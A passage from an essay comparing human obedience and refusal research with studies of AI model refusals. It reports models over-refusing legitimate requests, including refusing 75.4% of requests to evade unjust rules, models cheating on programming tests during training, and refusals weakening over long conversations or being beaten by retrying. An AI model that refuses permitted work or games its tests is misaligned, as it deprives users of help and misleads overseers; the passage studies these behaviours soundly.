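In the experiment by Caspar's team, people who felt more responsible refused more often, but they rated their responsibility only afterwards. Srinivasan's team assigned responsibility before the work began, which is better evidence that responsibility changes behaviour. But the safety lead also had a clear instruction to look for problems, which may explain part of the effect.

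The outcome is similar in people and models, but the causes may differ. A bystander may fear looking foolish or assume that somebody else has already called for help. A programmer agent in the team had instructions covering only its own part of the program. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that keeping to such instructions can be sensible, because agents that exceed them can also cause harm.

Dissent may still help models refuse, even though mutual review failed. A reviewer who asks for changes is still helping to finish the job, whereas Milgram's rebels stopped working. A closer test would be to give a team of agents a harmful task and have one openly refuse and explain why. The agents should be different models, because copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and a second copy's agreement adds less than a second person's would.

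### Ending the conversation

People rarely use their right to leave an obedience experiment, perhaps because they would have to confront the experimenter. Some language models can now end a conversation with an abusive user. Refusals weaken as a conversation gets longer, so if this option helps models, it probably does so by preventing later replies rather than by sparing them a confrontation.

Letting a model end a conversation could have a large benefit. Most of Jamil and Schmitt's medical conversations that began with a safe reply later turned unsafe, and none would have if the model had stopped after the first reply. But those users were describing a serious illness, so ending the conversation could itself have been dangerous. A determined attacker could also open a new conversation and try again. A fair test would give the same attackers a model with and without the option to leave,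 and count the unsafe replies they obtained across all their attempts.

Ending conversations early would also hurt users who have a good reason for asking. In Zheng's experiment, the first replies contained 11% to 38% of the harmless information that users needed, depending on the model. When users explained their purpose in later messages, this rose to 37% to 75%. For example, one simulated user who asked how to impersonate a celebrity on social media later explained that they were studying marketing.

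Taking users' explanations into account carried some risk of harmful replies. The researchers rated the most harmful reply in each conversation from 1 to 5, with 4 or above counting as harmful. When users explained themselves, the average rating rose from 1.5 to 2.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 1.5 to 3.9 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Part of the increase is automatic, because longer conversations have more replies and so more chances for a harmful one.

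### Inoculation, forgetting and over-refusal

Inoculation can protect people against arguments they haven't heard before, and recovery examples helped models resist attacks that the examples didn't imitate, though neither protection is complete. The mechanisms probably differ, since inoculated people seem to think of their own counterarguments, while adversarial training directly changes which replies a model is likely to produce.

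Resistance also fades differently in people and models. People soon lose much of the benefit of an inoculation message. Time alone doesn't weaken a model's refusals, but a long conversation or further training can. Further training isn't always harmful. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later training with rewards, and the model's behaviour continued to improve. That later training also aimed to make the model harmless, so training for another purpose might not preserve the benefits.

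Warnings can also make people distrust honest messages. The equivalent in models is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. Cui and colleagues compared 32 models and found that the safer ones also tended to over-refuse more, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) cite this result in *Blind Refusal* and note that tests of over-refusal usually involve requests that only sound dangerous. They instead studied requests to break rules that don't deserve to be followed.

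Pattison and colleagues used a language model to write 1,290 requests. In some, the user wanted to evade a reasonable rule. In the others, the rule was unjust or absurd, the authority had no right to impose it, or the user had a good reason for an exception. In one request, a journalist was trying to get around censorship by an authoritarian government. They excluded cases where the injustice was open to debate, then tested 18 model versions from seven families.

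The models refused 75.4% of requests to evade rules that did not deserve to be followed. This includes replies that offered sympathy or suggested a legal route without giving the help requested. Some refusals were reasonable because the answer could have helped with something dangerous, but the models still refused 59.6% of requests that carried no such risk. They refused about 96% of requests to evade reasonable rules, so they distinguished somewhat between the two kinds of rules.

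If a model should refuse requests to evade reasonable rules and help with requests to evade bad ones, then *d′* (how well it tells the two apart) is about 1.0 for all the models together (1.73 − 0.69). Grok 4 helped much more often, with 58% of requests to evade bad rules but also 33.5% of requests to evade reasonable ones. Its *d′* is about 0.6, so it was less inclined to refuse but no better at telling when it should.

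More than half of the models' refusals included reasoning about whether the rule deserved to be followed. The true share is probably lower, because the automated judge tended to flag such reasoning where human reviewers found none. Some models discussed what was wrong with a rule and still declined to help anyone break it. Many of Milgram's participants also said that something was wrong and then failed to act on it, but they gave in to a person who was pressing them. No one was pressing the models to refuse, so the two cases are probably alike only in outcome. Training that rewards refusal is a more likely explanation for the models' behavior.

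These results also show that a model that refuses more often is not always resisting authority more. A person who refuses in an obedience experiment is defying an authority, but a model that refuses to help the journalist does what the censor wants, possibly because its developer trained it to avoid helping people break rules.

Despite its name, "inoculation prompting" works quite differently from McGuire's method, in which participants saw a bad argument fail. Developers use it when their training examples contain bad behavior, such as cheating on programming tests. During training they add an instruction to behave that way, so that the model learns to cheat only when told to. They then remove the instruction and hope that the cheating stops.

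Kutasov's team put an instruction to be ruthless before examples of Claude behaving well, so that the model would learn to behave well despite the instruction. This is closer to McGuire's idea than inoculation prompting, which puts a similar instruction before examples of bad behaviour.

### Repeated tests and social costs

Researchers can put the same request to a model thousands of times, and it starts afresh each time. Jordan ran 600 conversations per model in each of the main conditions. A person who has taken part in Milgram's experiment knows that the shocks are fake, so they can't be a naive participant again.

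A refusal rate can mean different things for people and models. When 21% of students refused to write the message, each student had decided only once, so we don't know whether the same students would have refused on another day. A model that refuses 21% of the time may refuse a request on one attempt and grant it on another, so an attacker may succeed by asking again in a new conversation.

Developers can also retrain a model when it fails and give every user the improved version, whereas people have to learn one at a time and forget at different rates. But test results may go out of date sooner for models than for people. Eight of the nine models in Jordan's experiments were versions that their developers could change without notice, so the same test might give different results a few months later.

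A person who refuses may have to disappoint someone, seem rude or lose a job. An ally or an easy exit may help partly by reducing these risks. We have no good reason to think that a model faces them during a conversation, but it may face a kind of social pressure earlier, when developers reward it for replies that people like. Köbis and colleagues suggest this may be why the newer models in their study responded less to messages against cheating than GPT-4 did. If they are right, developers would have to change what they reward during training, because a supportive colleague in the conversation could not remove the earlier pressure.
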